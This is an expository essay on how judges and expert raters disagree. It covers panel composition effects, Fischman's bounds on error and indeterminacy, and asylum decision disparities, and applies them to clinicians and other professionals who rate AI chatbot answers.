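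Edwards relied heavily on unanimity, arguing that if Republican and Democratic appointees nearly always reach the same decision together, the law presumably required it. Cohen checked this by repeating the analysis on unanimous decisions alone, which make up about 97% of the total, and found the same pattern. All-Republican and all-Democratic panels ruled unanimously for each side at different rates. Since the two kinds of panel hear similar cases, some litigants who lost 3–0 would have won before other judges.

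He also criticized earlier studies for using small samples that left out unpublished decisions, and for using the appointing president's party as a crude measure of a judge's views. Cohen's dataset avoids the sampling problems, and a crude measure would normally make the effect look smaller than it is.

Edwards's most serious complaint was that researchers ignored what matters most in an appeal: the record, the law, the precedents and the judges' deliberations. Random assignment controls for the first three, because no kind of panel systematically receives stronger appeals. It doesn't control for deliberation, which starts after the court has chosen the panel and may be how composition affects the result. Edwards thought that judges who work well together listen to one another and reach better decisions. The composition studies are compatible with that view, but they contradict the stronger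 claim that it makes no difference which judges are deliberating.

### Persuasion, strategy or silence

A lone judge can change a panel's results, which is puzzling because the other two can always outvote that judge. One explanation is that the lone judge persuades two like-minded colleagues, perhaps by pointing out a fact or precedent they had overlooked.

Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller proposed a strategic explanation in 1998. In their account, the lone judge is a potential whistleblower who can threaten to write a dissent showing that the majority has ignored the law. The majority moderates its decision to avoid the embarrassment.

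Epstein and colleagues put more weight on dissent aversion and on how strongly each judge feels. Suppose two judges mildly prefer to uphold the lower court and the third is determined to reverse it. One of the two gives way to avoid ill will, perhaps hoping for a favor in a later case. The other then sees little point in dissenting alone. The panel reverses unanimously, although two of the judges preferred to uphold.

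Votes alone can hardly distinguish these explanations, since they all predict that mixed panels will be more moderate. The abortion cases don't help much either, because judges with firm views about abortion would be both unwilling to go along quietly and hard to persuade.

President Trump's appointees offer a better test of whether the threat of a dissent moves a majority. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler estimate that, on panels with two Democratic appointees, Trump appointees dissented about 7.8% of the time and other Republican appointees about 3.4%. If the threat matters, panels with a Trump appointee should have reached more conservative results. The researchers found no significant difference in results, though their data could have missed a gap of a few percentage points.

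Sunstein and colleagues also suspect group polarization, in which like-minded people move toward a more extreme position after talking to one another. All-Democratic panels were more liberal than panels with two Democratic appointees. But nobody knows how these judges would have voted alone, so they may have pushed one another further or had no Republican appointee to restrain them. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2013), a later book by Epstein, Landes and Posner, reports that judges in the minority tend to conform and that panel composition matters, but it finds no group polarization.

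### Whether the cases had a right answer

These studies show that random mistakes can't be the only reason judges disagree. Such mistakes would be about as common on one kind of panel as on another, so they wouldn't make results vary with the judges' party. Either some judges make systematic mistakes or some cases leave judges a choice.

The statistics can't show whether one panel is wrong or the law leaves the question open. In a hypothetical case, a prisoner says that guards ignored a serious illness, and the trial judge dismisses the case for lack of evidence. An all-Democratic panel would revive it, and an all-Republican panel would not. A follower of Dworkin would conclude that one panel is wrong, perhaps because its judges misunderstand how far they should defer to a trial judge. A follower of Hart could answer that the standard for dismissing a case doesn't settle every case, and that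 judges with different sympathies decide the unsettled ones differently. Both would expect the pattern that Cohen found, so Cohen takes no position on whether Democratic appointees protect weaker parties too much or Republican appointees protect them too little.

Finding no party difference wouldn't prove that there was a right answer. In property cases, Republican and Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side at nearly the same rate (23% and 20%). The law may have been clear, or judges may have disagreed for reasons unrelated to party. Two Democratic appointees can differ as much as a Democratic and a Republican one, and differences in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The gap between kinds of panel is therefore only a minimum for inconsistency, and the legal scholar Joshua Fischman has worked out how to put limits on the rest.

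Judges' reasons are more useful than their votes for telling whether a disagreement comes from a mistake. A judge who overlooked a binding precedent would probably admit the mistake once someone pointed it out. If two judges cite the same precedents but weigh them differently, there may be no mistake that either would recognize. No one can make this distinction from a physician's preference label alone.

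### Votes before and after discussion

Appeals judges publish their votes after learning what the other two judges on the panel think. Supreme Court justices first vote in a private conference, and researchers have records of those votes. Epstein and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck that compared conference votes with final votes from 1969 to 1985. At least one justice switched sides in 36.6% of cases, generally to join the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he first voted with the minority, but ended up dissenting in only 3.3% of those where he first voted with the majority. Even the conference vote isn't fully independent, since the justices hear one another's views as they cast it.

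Votes recorded before discussion measure how differently people apply a standard on their own, including mistakes a colleague would easily catch. Votes recorded afterward measure the disagreement that remains once some people have corrected a mistake, others have changed their minds, and others have decided the point isn't worth arguing about. The final vote doesn't show which of these happened.

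A unanimous vote after discussion may therefore be weaker evidence than the same vote from people who judged separately, since someone who just follows a colleague adds no information. Discussion also makes courts hard to compare with groups of raters who work alone. The eight physicians in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, who worked separately, agreed 59% of the time, while appeals panels are unanimous in about 97% of cases. This doesn't show that law is more determinate than medicine, because the physicians had three labels to choose from, whereas the judges could confer and usually had a lower court's decision that they could leave in place. A fair comparison would need the judges' views from before they conferred, which the published decisions don't contain. A developer who lets raters confer can preserve this information by recording each rater's private vote first.

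## How much error or indeterminacy a given level of disagreement implies

If two judges would decide the same case differently, either one of them is wrong or the law allows both results. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) uses this fact to calculate how much error or indeterminacy a set of decisions must contain, without needing to know which decisions were correct.

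Fischman defines three rates. Inconsistency is how often two randomly chosen judges would disagree. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law doesn't require a particular result. Error is the share in which a judge's decision conflicts with a result the law requires.

Low inconsistency doesn't imply low error. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges make the same wrong decision in every case, so they never disagree. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, the error rate falls from 100% to 67%, but inconsistency rises from zero to 67%. Similarly, adding a well-informed specialist to a panel of raters who share a misconception could lower their agreement while improving the labels.

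### What voting rates reveal about disagreement

When a single judge decides each case, researchers cannot observe how another judge would have decided it. They can only see how often each judge rules for one side, and random assignment makes those rates comparable. Suppose two judges each rule for the plaintiff half of the time. They could disagree in none of the cases, if they favor the same plaintiffs, or in all of them, if they favor opposite ones. If both tossed coins, they would disagree half of the time. Each judge's rate of ruling for the plaintiff would be the same in all three situations.

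When the rates differ, the judges must disagree about some cases. If two judges would rule for the plaintiff in shares p_i and p_j of the same cases, the share I_ij on which they disagree has these limits:

$$|p_i - p_j| \le I_{ij} \le \min(p_i + p_j,\; 2 - p_i - p_j)$$

Two judges disagree least when the one who rules for plaintiffs less often does so only in cases where the other does too. They disagree most when their rulings for plaintiffs overlap as little as possible. If their rates of ruling for plaintiffs, p_i and p_j, add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable, and the maximum disagreement is 2 − p_i − p_j.

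Fischman illustrates this with two justices of the US Supreme Court. In the terms from 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas cast liberal votes 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62% of the time. From those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. But the justices vote on the same cases, so the true figure is available:

| | Thomas conservative | Thomas liberal |
|---|---|---|
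| Ginsburg conservative | 34% | 4% |
| Ginsburg liberal | 37% | 25% |

They disagreed in 41% of cases. Had their votes been unrelated, they would have disagreed in about 55%.

The same reasoning works for a group of raters. Suppose five clinicians each review a different random share of a chatbot's answers and flag 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 45% of them as unsafe. The average gap between the ten possible pairs of clinicians is 16 percentage points, so their inconsistency is at least 16%. It can't exceed 46%, which it would reach if the five, given the same answers, spread their flags as evenly as possible, with 70% of answers getting one flag and 30% getting two.

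When raters compare pairs of answers shown in random order, each rater will choose the first answer about half of the time, and their disagreement could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. To learn anything from the rates, a developer has to sort the choices by some property of the answers. If one clinician picks the more cautious answer 70% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time, they disagree on at least 30% of the pairs.

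### Deriving the tradeoff

Suppose the guidelines require clinicians to flag a share a of the answers, allow either verdict on a share d, and require them to pass the rest. A clinician who flags a share p that is smaller than a has wrongly passed at least a − p of the answers. If p is larger than a + d, the clinician has wrongly flagged at least p − a − d. A clinician whose rate is between a and a + d may have made no errors.

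Nobody knows a, so the calculation tries every possible value and keeps the one that gives the lowest average error. For n clinicians who review equal shares, the least possible average error is

$$E_{\min}(d) = \min_{0 \le a \le 1-d}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\max(a - p_j,\,0) + \max(p_j - a - d,\,0)\Big]$$

If the right-answer thesis holds for every item, d is zero. Error is then lowest when a equals the middle clinician's rate, 25%. The five clinicians' rates differ from 25% by 15, 5, 0, 5 and 20 points, an average of 9, so at least 9% of their verdicts are wrong.

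If a tenth of the answers have no single correct verdict, the value of a that gives the least error is 20%, and any rate from 20% to 30% could be free of error. Only the clinicians who flag 10% and 45% fall outside that range, by 10 and 15 points, so the average error across all five clinicians is at least 5%. For no clinician to be wrong, the range has to run from 10% to 45%, which means 35% of the answers must have no single correct verdict.

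| Answers with no single correct verdict | Least possible error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 35% | 0% |

Fischman calls the graph of these combinations the indeterminacy-error curve. Combinations below the curve are impossible.

The true error rate could be much higher than the 9% minimum. It equals the minimum only if the middle clinician is always right and stricter clinicians would flag every answer that a more lenient one would. It could reach 91% if the correct verdict were always the opposite of the majority's. Fischman considers that kind of result implausible in most courts, but thinks it could happen where the law is out of date. Medical consensus can also be out of date, as it was among ulcer specialists in 1980.

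Outside evidence can raise the minimum possible error even if it doesn't show which answers are unsafe. Suppose patient records show that at least 40% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe. Four of the five clinicians then flag too few, and if every answer has a correct verdict, this minimum rises from 9% to 16%.

Small samples can create apparent differences between raters. If all five clinicians had a true rate of 25% and each reviewed 50 answers, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 14 percentage points between the highest and lowest observed rates. With 1,000 answers each, the gap would be about 3 points. Fischman corrects for this by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data to estimate how far chance inflates the minimum.

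### Asylum cases in New York

In a conference draft of the article, Fischman applied the method to US immigration courts, where a single judge decides whether an applicant has a "well-founded fear of persecution" and so qualifies for asylum. To keep the judges' cases similar, he used only cases from New York in 2003 in which the applicant was Chinese and had applied before any deportation proceedings began. The court assigned these 2,593 cases to judges more or less at random. Among the 27 judges who decided at least 50 of them, the share of applicants who won asylum ranged from 2% to 89%. The other judges' rates were spread fairly evenly in between, so a few unusual judges don't explain the range.

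Fischman counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as losses. Applicants were more likely to give up when they were assigned a strict judge, so leaving those claims out would have made strict judges look more lenient than they were. A developer who lets clinicians skip answers and then excludes those answers from the data can introduce the same bias.

Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed in 28.8% to 51.7% of the cases. If every case had one correct outcome, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If a fifth of the cases had no single correct outcome, at least 10% were wrong. The judges could all have been right only if at least 84% of the cases had no single correct outcome.

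The 84% is slightly below the 87-point gap between the two most extreme judges, and Fischman doesn't explain the difference. He also warns in the draft that his method of allowing for chance needed correcting, though he expected this to change the results little. The gap is so large that neither problem affects the main finding.

Some mixture of error and indeterminacy seems more likely than either extreme. Fischman suggests that judges may differ in how readily they believe applicants and in how they interpret "well-founded fear." Judges who disagree about whether the police detained someone can't all be right, but there may be no exact answer to how much danger makes a fear well-founded. Better training should reduce errors, but Fischman points out that if judges are using discretion, it is less obvious why better-trained judges or an appeal court should be the ones to exercise it.

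A larger set of decisions has a similar spread. *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions*, from the research organization TRAC, covers 24,164 asylum claims by Chinese nationals before 34 immigration judges in New York. The judges' denial rates ran from 7.3% to 92.8%. In Chicago, the range was only 67.4% to 78.2%. Chicago's judges may have thought more alike, but there were only three of them, and a small group is less likely to include an extreme judge.

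The share of answers that must be indeterminate for no judge to be wrong depends only on the judges who flag the most and the fewest answers, so adding judges can raise it but never lower it. If a sixth clinician joined the panel and flagged 90% of the answers, that share would rise from 35% to 80%. Most developers would sooner conclude that the new clinician was making mistakes than that 80% of the answers were indeterminate.

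Changes in these gaps over time are also hard to interpret. TRAC's *Latest Data from Immigration Courts* reports that disparities between judges had declined in ten of the fifteen districts that decide most asylum cases. Smaller disparities reduce the minimum amount of error or indeterminacy, but they don't show that more decisions were right, because judges can become more alike by adopting the same mistake.

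### How many appeals are easy

*How Many Cases Are Easy?* (Fischman, 2020) uses a similar calculation to test judges' estimate that only about 10% of appeals are hard. It divides cases into easy ones, in which reasonable judges shouldn't disagree, and hard ones. A judge who gets an easy case wrong has made a clear error. Followers of Dworkin can accept this version more readily because it doesn't assume that hard cases lack correct answers.

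Suppose two judges hear equal numbers of cases and their rates of voting for labor unions differ by 12 percentage points. If 10% of the cases are hard, those cases can account for at most 10 points of the gap. The other 2 points must come from clear errors by at least one judge, so the average clear-error rate across the two judges is at least 1%.

Fischman found widespread disagreement in asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit. Many of those cases must have been hard, or the judges made many clear errors, or both. In labor and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, the votes were consistent with 90% of cases being easy and 1% of decisions being clear errors.

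The D.C. result shows that judges can differ visibly in how they vote even if the great majority of cases are easy. It doesn't confirm the judges' estimate of 10%, because the same votes are also consistent with more hard cases and fewer errors, and because appeals judges often go along with their colleagues, which probably makes their voting rates more similar than their private views are.

### Strict judges who are sometimes lenient

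The minimum that voting rates imply is accurate only if a judge who is stricter overall is at least as strict in every case. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) tested how far judges depart from this pattern by separating leniency (how often a judge approves claims) from consistency (whether judges who approve claims equally often approve the same ones).

Norris studied Canada's Federal Court, which hears appeals from people denied refugee status. One judge decides whether an appeal is arguable, and if it is, a judge holds a full hearing. The result of the hearing is a check on the first decision. Suppose two judges each let through 15 of 100 appeals, and nine of one judge's 15 succeed at the hearing but only four of the other's. If the court assigned the appeals at random, the judge with nine successes is probably better at identifying strong cases.

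One version of Norris's *Judicial Errors* estimates that judges who approve the same share of claimants disagree about 13% of them. Comparing their approval rates alone would give a minimum disagreement of zero. On average, an equally strict colleague would have rejected 58% of the people a judge approved. Another version makes fewer assumptions and finds that judges disagree on at least 17% of appeals, although they approve only 14%. This minimum is two and a half times the one that existing methods gave.

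Norris attributes this disagreement mainly to individual errors rather than ideological differences, but calls the evidence suggestive. Judges became much more consistent with experience, especially in their first year, and those in their first five years were less consistent when they were busy. A heavy workload doesn't change what the law requires, so this supports Norris's interpretation. But inexperienced or overworked judges might also be more erratic in cases where the law leaves them a choice, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

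Other courts also have strict judges who are sometimes lenient. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* summarizes a 2026 study by the economist Henrik Sigstad of more than 2,900 cases from Norway, Brazil and the United States, each voted on by several judges. The judges' usual order of strictness did not hold in up to half of the cases where they disagreed. For example, a judge who is tough on drug crime may be lenient toward white-collar crime. The table of Thomas's and Ginsburg's votes has a milder example, with Thomas taking the liberal side and Ginsburg the conservative one in 4% of cases, or about a tenth of their disagreements.

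Sigstad also found that the judges who voted for the tougher result were still stricter on average. Voting rates therefore provide information about how judges differ, but the minimum disagreement researchers calculate from them will usually be too low.

Sorting items by type can reveal some of the disagreement that overall rates hide. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are about drugs and half about mental health, and two clinicians each flag 25% overall. One flags 40% of the drug answers and 10% of the mental health answers, and the other does the reverse. Their overall rates are compatible with complete agreement. But within each subject they disagree on at least 30% of answers, and if every answer has a correct verdict, at least 15% of their combined verdicts are wrong. Fischman shows that dividing cases this way can narrow the limits on inconsistency and never widens them.

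### When everyone judges the same items

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving every judge the same cases. Norris recounts that Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge did this with 50 federal trial judges in 1974. The judges proposed very different sentences for the same offender, and judges who were always harsh or always lenient accounted for only a small part of the difference.

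Critics of studies that use hypothetical cases object that judges may behave differently when no lawyers are arguing before them and there is no real person to sentence. This is less of a problem for raters of AI answers, because they judge the actual answer rather than a summary of it. Fischman could only imagine the ideal experiment, in which two judges hear exactly the same case without knowing what the other decided, but a developer can run the equivalent by having two clinicians rate the same answer independently.

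Suppose all five clinicians now review every answer and flag the same shares as before. The developer can see how they divide on each one. If an answer has a correct verdict and the vote is three to two, at least two clinicians are wrong. Averaging the size of the minority over all answers gives the least possible error if each has a correct verdict. If some don't, the lowest figure comes from assuming that they are the most divided ones. The result depends heavily on how much the clinicians' flags overlap:

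| | Flags overlap as much as possible | Flags overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 16% | 46% |
| Least error if every answer has a correct verdict | 9% | 26% |
| Least error if a tenth of answers do not | 5% | 22% |
| Share without a correct verdict needed for zero error | 35% | 100% |

The five clinicians' flag rates are 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 45% in both columns, so a developer who gave each answer to only one clinician couldn't tell the two situations apart. Having all five review a random sample of the answers is enough to estimate how much their flags overlap.

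Even if all five clinicians rate every item, their ratings can't reveal a mistake they all share, or show whether a three-to-two vote comes from error or from guidelines that allow either verdict.

### Whether determinacy can be measured at all

The legal scholar Jessie Allen argues in *Empirical Doctrine* (2015) that no data can show how determinate the law is. Allen accepts that researchers can measure how predictable decisions are. But, as Singer also argued, decisions can be predictable without legal rules determining them. To measure whether the rules determine the result, researchers would need a standard for which decisions are legally correct, and Allen argues that adopting one would violate basic features of the legal system they are studying.

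This is a good objection to any single figure for the share of cases without a correct answer. Fischman doesn't offer one, and he says the data can't show which possible combination of error and indeterminacy is more plausible. The objection doesn't apply to the minimums because they don't depend on a standard of correctness. The only assumption is that if the law requires one outcome, a judge who reaches the opposite outcome is wrong. Someone who thinks the law is whatever judges decide can say that no asylum judge in New York made an error, but then has to accept that at least 84% of the cases had no single correct outcome.

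Allen's objection is stronger when people use such data to compare areas of law. In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, Surden observes that legal outcomes are more determinate in some contexts than in others and proposes a way to describe the difference. Fischman's results would show that labor and environmental law in the D.C. Circuit is more determinate than asylum law in the Ninth if clear errors were equally rare in both courts, but the asylum judges may have made more of them.

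The curve also doesn't separate all the explanations for a split that matter to a developer. Its error rate combines random slips with systematic mistakes that come from shared training. An item counts as indeterminate if nothing requires one verdict over the other. That includes items the guidelines fail to cover and, if the perspectivists are right, items on which two groups of raters reach opposite verdicts and are both correct.

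A developer needs evidence beyond the clinicians' rates to choose a point on the curve. If tests on similar answers with known verdicts show that the five clinicians are wrong at most 3% of the time, then at least 20% of the chatbot's answers have no single correct verdict. If the guideline writers can show that they left the verdict open for at most 5% of the answers, then at least 7% of the clinicians' verdicts are wrong. Without such evidence, the rates are equally compatible with 9% error and no indeterminacy, and with 35% indeterminacy and no error.

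## What expert raters of AI answers disagree about

Interviewing raters is one way to find out why they disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score AI answers about mental health, then interviewed each of them about how they had scored the answers.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, such as a man whose hangovers are affecting his work. The messages covered ten risks, such as a chatbot supporting suicidal thoughts or scolding someone for symptoms of ADHD. Four AI models each answered every message, producing 360 answers.

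The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then worked alone, scoring every answer on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The table gives their average scores and two measures of agreement, the intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha:

| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Intraclass correlation | Alpha |
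|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Size of possible harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
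| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

By a common convention, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, and every factor falls well short of that.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some topics than others. For answers about suicide, their scores lay 0.598 points from the three-person average, about the same as for hallucinations (0.602) but further than for ADHD (0.461). The gap between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale, and with 45 possible pairs of topics, it could have arisen by chance. Better evidence is that seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm, which made up only a fifth of the dataset.

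In the interviews, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat. Rater C emphasized the user's cultural background and had the highest standards for empathy and boundaries. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that more discussion wouldn't resolve the conflict.

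### How much of the conflict is severity

The team used the "absolute agreement" version of the intraclass correlation, which counts a severity difference as disagreement. With V for variance, which measures how spread out scores are, that version and the "consistency" version are:

$$\text{absolute agreement} = \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{rest}}} \qquad\qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

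V_answers is the variance from differences between the answers, V_raters is the variance from differences between the raters' averages, and V_rest is the remaining variance. On boundaries, the three psychiatrists' averages have a variance of about 0.82. If each psychiatrist's own scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7, V_answers and V_rest would add up to about 0.49. Removing V_raters would then raise the figure from 0.087 to about 0.23, which is still poor.

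Alpha can also be negative because one rater is harsher than another. Suppose one rater gives four answers 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another gives the same answers 2, 2, 2 and 3. They rank the answers identically, but their alpha is −0.47. So the alpha of −0.203 on boundaries could reflect differences in severity, and it doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' suggestion that one psychiatrist scored an answer high when the others scored it low.

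Rater C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 answers (92%). C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A scored 4, which the paper treats as a sign of fundamentally different standards. But C also gave a 2 to 89% of the other answers, so A's score hardly helps to predict C's. C gave both answers a 2 in about 85% of random pairs. C's scores don't rank those pairs, so they can't contradict a ranking by A or B. If C had compared the two answers directly, C might have shown a preference that the scores don't capture, or might have chosen at random.

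Differences in strictness can't explain all the disagreement. On active listening, the three raters' averages were within 0.4 points of one another, but agreement was still poor. Rater C also wasn't strict on every factor, and gave the highest scores of the three on both harm factors. A 5 on the study's scale means no foreseeable harm, so C considered the answers safer than A and B did. The paper takes C's scores to mean the opposite, that C saw the most danger in the answers. C could have read the scale backwards, but the scoring page displayed a description of every level. The scale's definition therefore undermines the paper's claim that C found the answers both more harmful and less helpful.

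Comparing two answers directly removes the effect of a rater's general severity, but not the effect of different priorities. If one answer is warm and the other is cold but gives a crisis line, rater B might choose the first and rater A the second. To see how much disagreement would remain, we would need to know how often the psychiatrists put answers in the same order, which the paper doesn't report. Other researchers could calculate this from the experts' ratings in the study's public repository, *lohfmh-dataset*.

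### Whether the conflict is irreducible

With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, the study can't separate the effect of outlook from other differences between the psychiatrists. Rater A had four years of experience and treated children and adolescents, while B had thirteen years and treated adults. Either difference might explain their scores just as well as "safety first" does. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three people can't represent psychiatry, and that nobody scored an answer twice, so they couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was.

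The interviews also took place after the scoring, and people's explanations don't always match what they did. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts who had scored business proposals. The researchers adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, first using only facts about the expert's background. When they added the expert's own explanation of their scoring, the model matched the expert's scores less often for seven of the nine. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or explained their scores differently in hindsight. The adjustment method may also have caused the drop, since it was designed for correcting facts.

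Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement may come from the scoring guide. For boundaries, a 2 means the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 means it states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. An answer that sends the user to a doctor but never mentions the chatbot's role fits half of each description. A gave a 4 and C gave a 2 to the same answer 163 times. If those answers state the chatbot's role clearly, C didn't follow the guide. If they overstep without a disclaimer, A didn't follow it. If they fall in between, the guide left the score to the psychiatrists' discretion. Reading the answers would largely settle which explanation is right, without requiring any psychiatrist to change their clinical philosophy.

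Rater B told the interviewers, "There's no blood test for a good response." As Dworkin argued about law, the lack of a proof doesn't show that there is no answer. Some of the psychiatrists' disagreements were factual, such as whether a reassuring answer leads people to put off treatment. B also said that the same response could help one patient and harm another, and that each rater had to imagine who was reading it. Two psychiatrists who picture different patients might agree completely if they knew who the patient was.

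The study shows that well-qualified people can apply the same scales very differently even after a calibration session, but it doesn't show that their disagreement can't be reduced.

### When physicians lack information

A much larger dataset on physicians suggests that missing information is a common source of disagreement. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well chatbots handle medical conversations. For part of the test, 186 physicians judged whether answers met specific criteria, with two physicians on most cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

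Physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The physicians agreed on about 78%, which gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

Severity mattered much less here than among the psychiatrists. Differences in physicians' overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, possibly because yes-or-no verdicts on narrow criteria leave less room for harshness than a five-point scale does. The choice of physicians can still affect the verdicts, because two equally lenient physicians can disagree about particular answers.

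The criterion accounted for another 15.8% of the variation. The remaining 81.8%, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe as noise, also includes real differences in whether answers meet a criterion. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the variation.

A separate group process among physicians had already sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

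| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when information was missing, but no more than usual when the medical question was unsettled. Two physicians who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that an answer should state that the evidence is mixed. Consistent with this, disagreement was lowest (19.2%) on criteria about expressing uncertainty and highest (30.0%) on criteria about asking for more context.

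This is evidence against the idea that experts disagree mainly because medicine has no answer. But the evidence is limited, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and conversations with missing context may differ in other ways. A better test would be to add the missing details and ask physicians to judge the same answers again.

Agreement also depends on which AI system wrote the answers. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians separately judged answers to 250 cases: a group of 90, mostly residents, and a group of 45, mostly senior doctors. Agreement between the groups was low on about 5% to 7% of cases for the three systems on which they agreed most, but on more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. An agreement figure from one system's answers may not hold for another's. These results don't show how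 much seniority matters, because two groups of residents might also have disagreed about those answers.

### Disagreement in other professions

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. The tasks would take an expert seven hours on average, and each comparison took more than an hour to judge. Even with that much care, the professionals agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

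If three professionals each pick the better of two pieces of work, and any two of them agree 71% of the time, the three split two to one on more than 40% of the pairs. If every pair has a correct winner, at least 14.5% of their choices are wrong.

The professionals considered style and layout as well as accuracy. Formatting was their most common reason for rejecting GPT-5's work. Some formatting problems are clear defects, such as black squares in a document, and others are matters of taste, so the 71% figure reflects both.

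The business experts in Lin and colleagues' study scored proposals for products based on patents. Before any adjustment, the language model exactly matched the expert's score between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Lin and colleagues interpret this range as a sign that the experts had very different styles. But a model that mostly gives 4s will match a generous expert more often than a strict one, so differences in severity may again explain much of the range. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another.

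The adjusted model matched the experts' scores 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% of the time for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that scores are easier to learn when the evidence is in the proposal itself. That fits the result for technical validity, but the model did almost as well on market size (34%), which seems to require at least as much outside knowledge as innovativeness.

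Published figures for legal work are harder to find. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), which examines disagreement over the reasons for court outcomes, reviews earlier attempts to classify why raters disagree. The causes include personal opinion, unclear text, carelessness, vague instructions, and changes in raters' moods and circumstances.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count of causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. They used two datasets of human preferences, built mainly from requests that real users sent to chatbots. For MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. For HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the team inferred each person's preference from the difference between their scores for the two answers. The team also restored the high-disagreement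 items that NVIDIA had left out of the main HelpSteer2 release.

Preferences counted as diverging if people favored different answers and at least one person felt strongly. This happened on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 preferences come from subtracting each person's two scores, which cancels that person's severity, so the 24% is disagreement that remains without it.

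The team then read samples of the disputed pairs and identified ten causes in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the AI is able to do | 4% | 4% |
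| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so the shares add up to more than 100%, and adding them within a class would count some pairs twice. The shares are also rough, because the team read at most 150 examples from each dataset, and three members who separately labeled the same examples agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6).

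Disagreements about errors fit the noise view best. In one HelpSteer2 pair, an answer recommended an ancient method for finding prime numbers to solve a different problem, and a rater who missed the mistake would be wrong. But two raters can also see the same mistake and disagree about how much it matters. Some disagreements about refusals have a correct answer too. When one user asked for "Three x 9 minus s3v3n," one of the answers claimed that it was impossible to evaluate, although it equals 20.

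Raters can disagree about an unclear request because they lack information that the user has. One user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. The request allows both readings, which makes the disagreement look more like indeterminacy, but the user probably had one in mind. Physicians similarly lack information when a patient's message leaves out important details.

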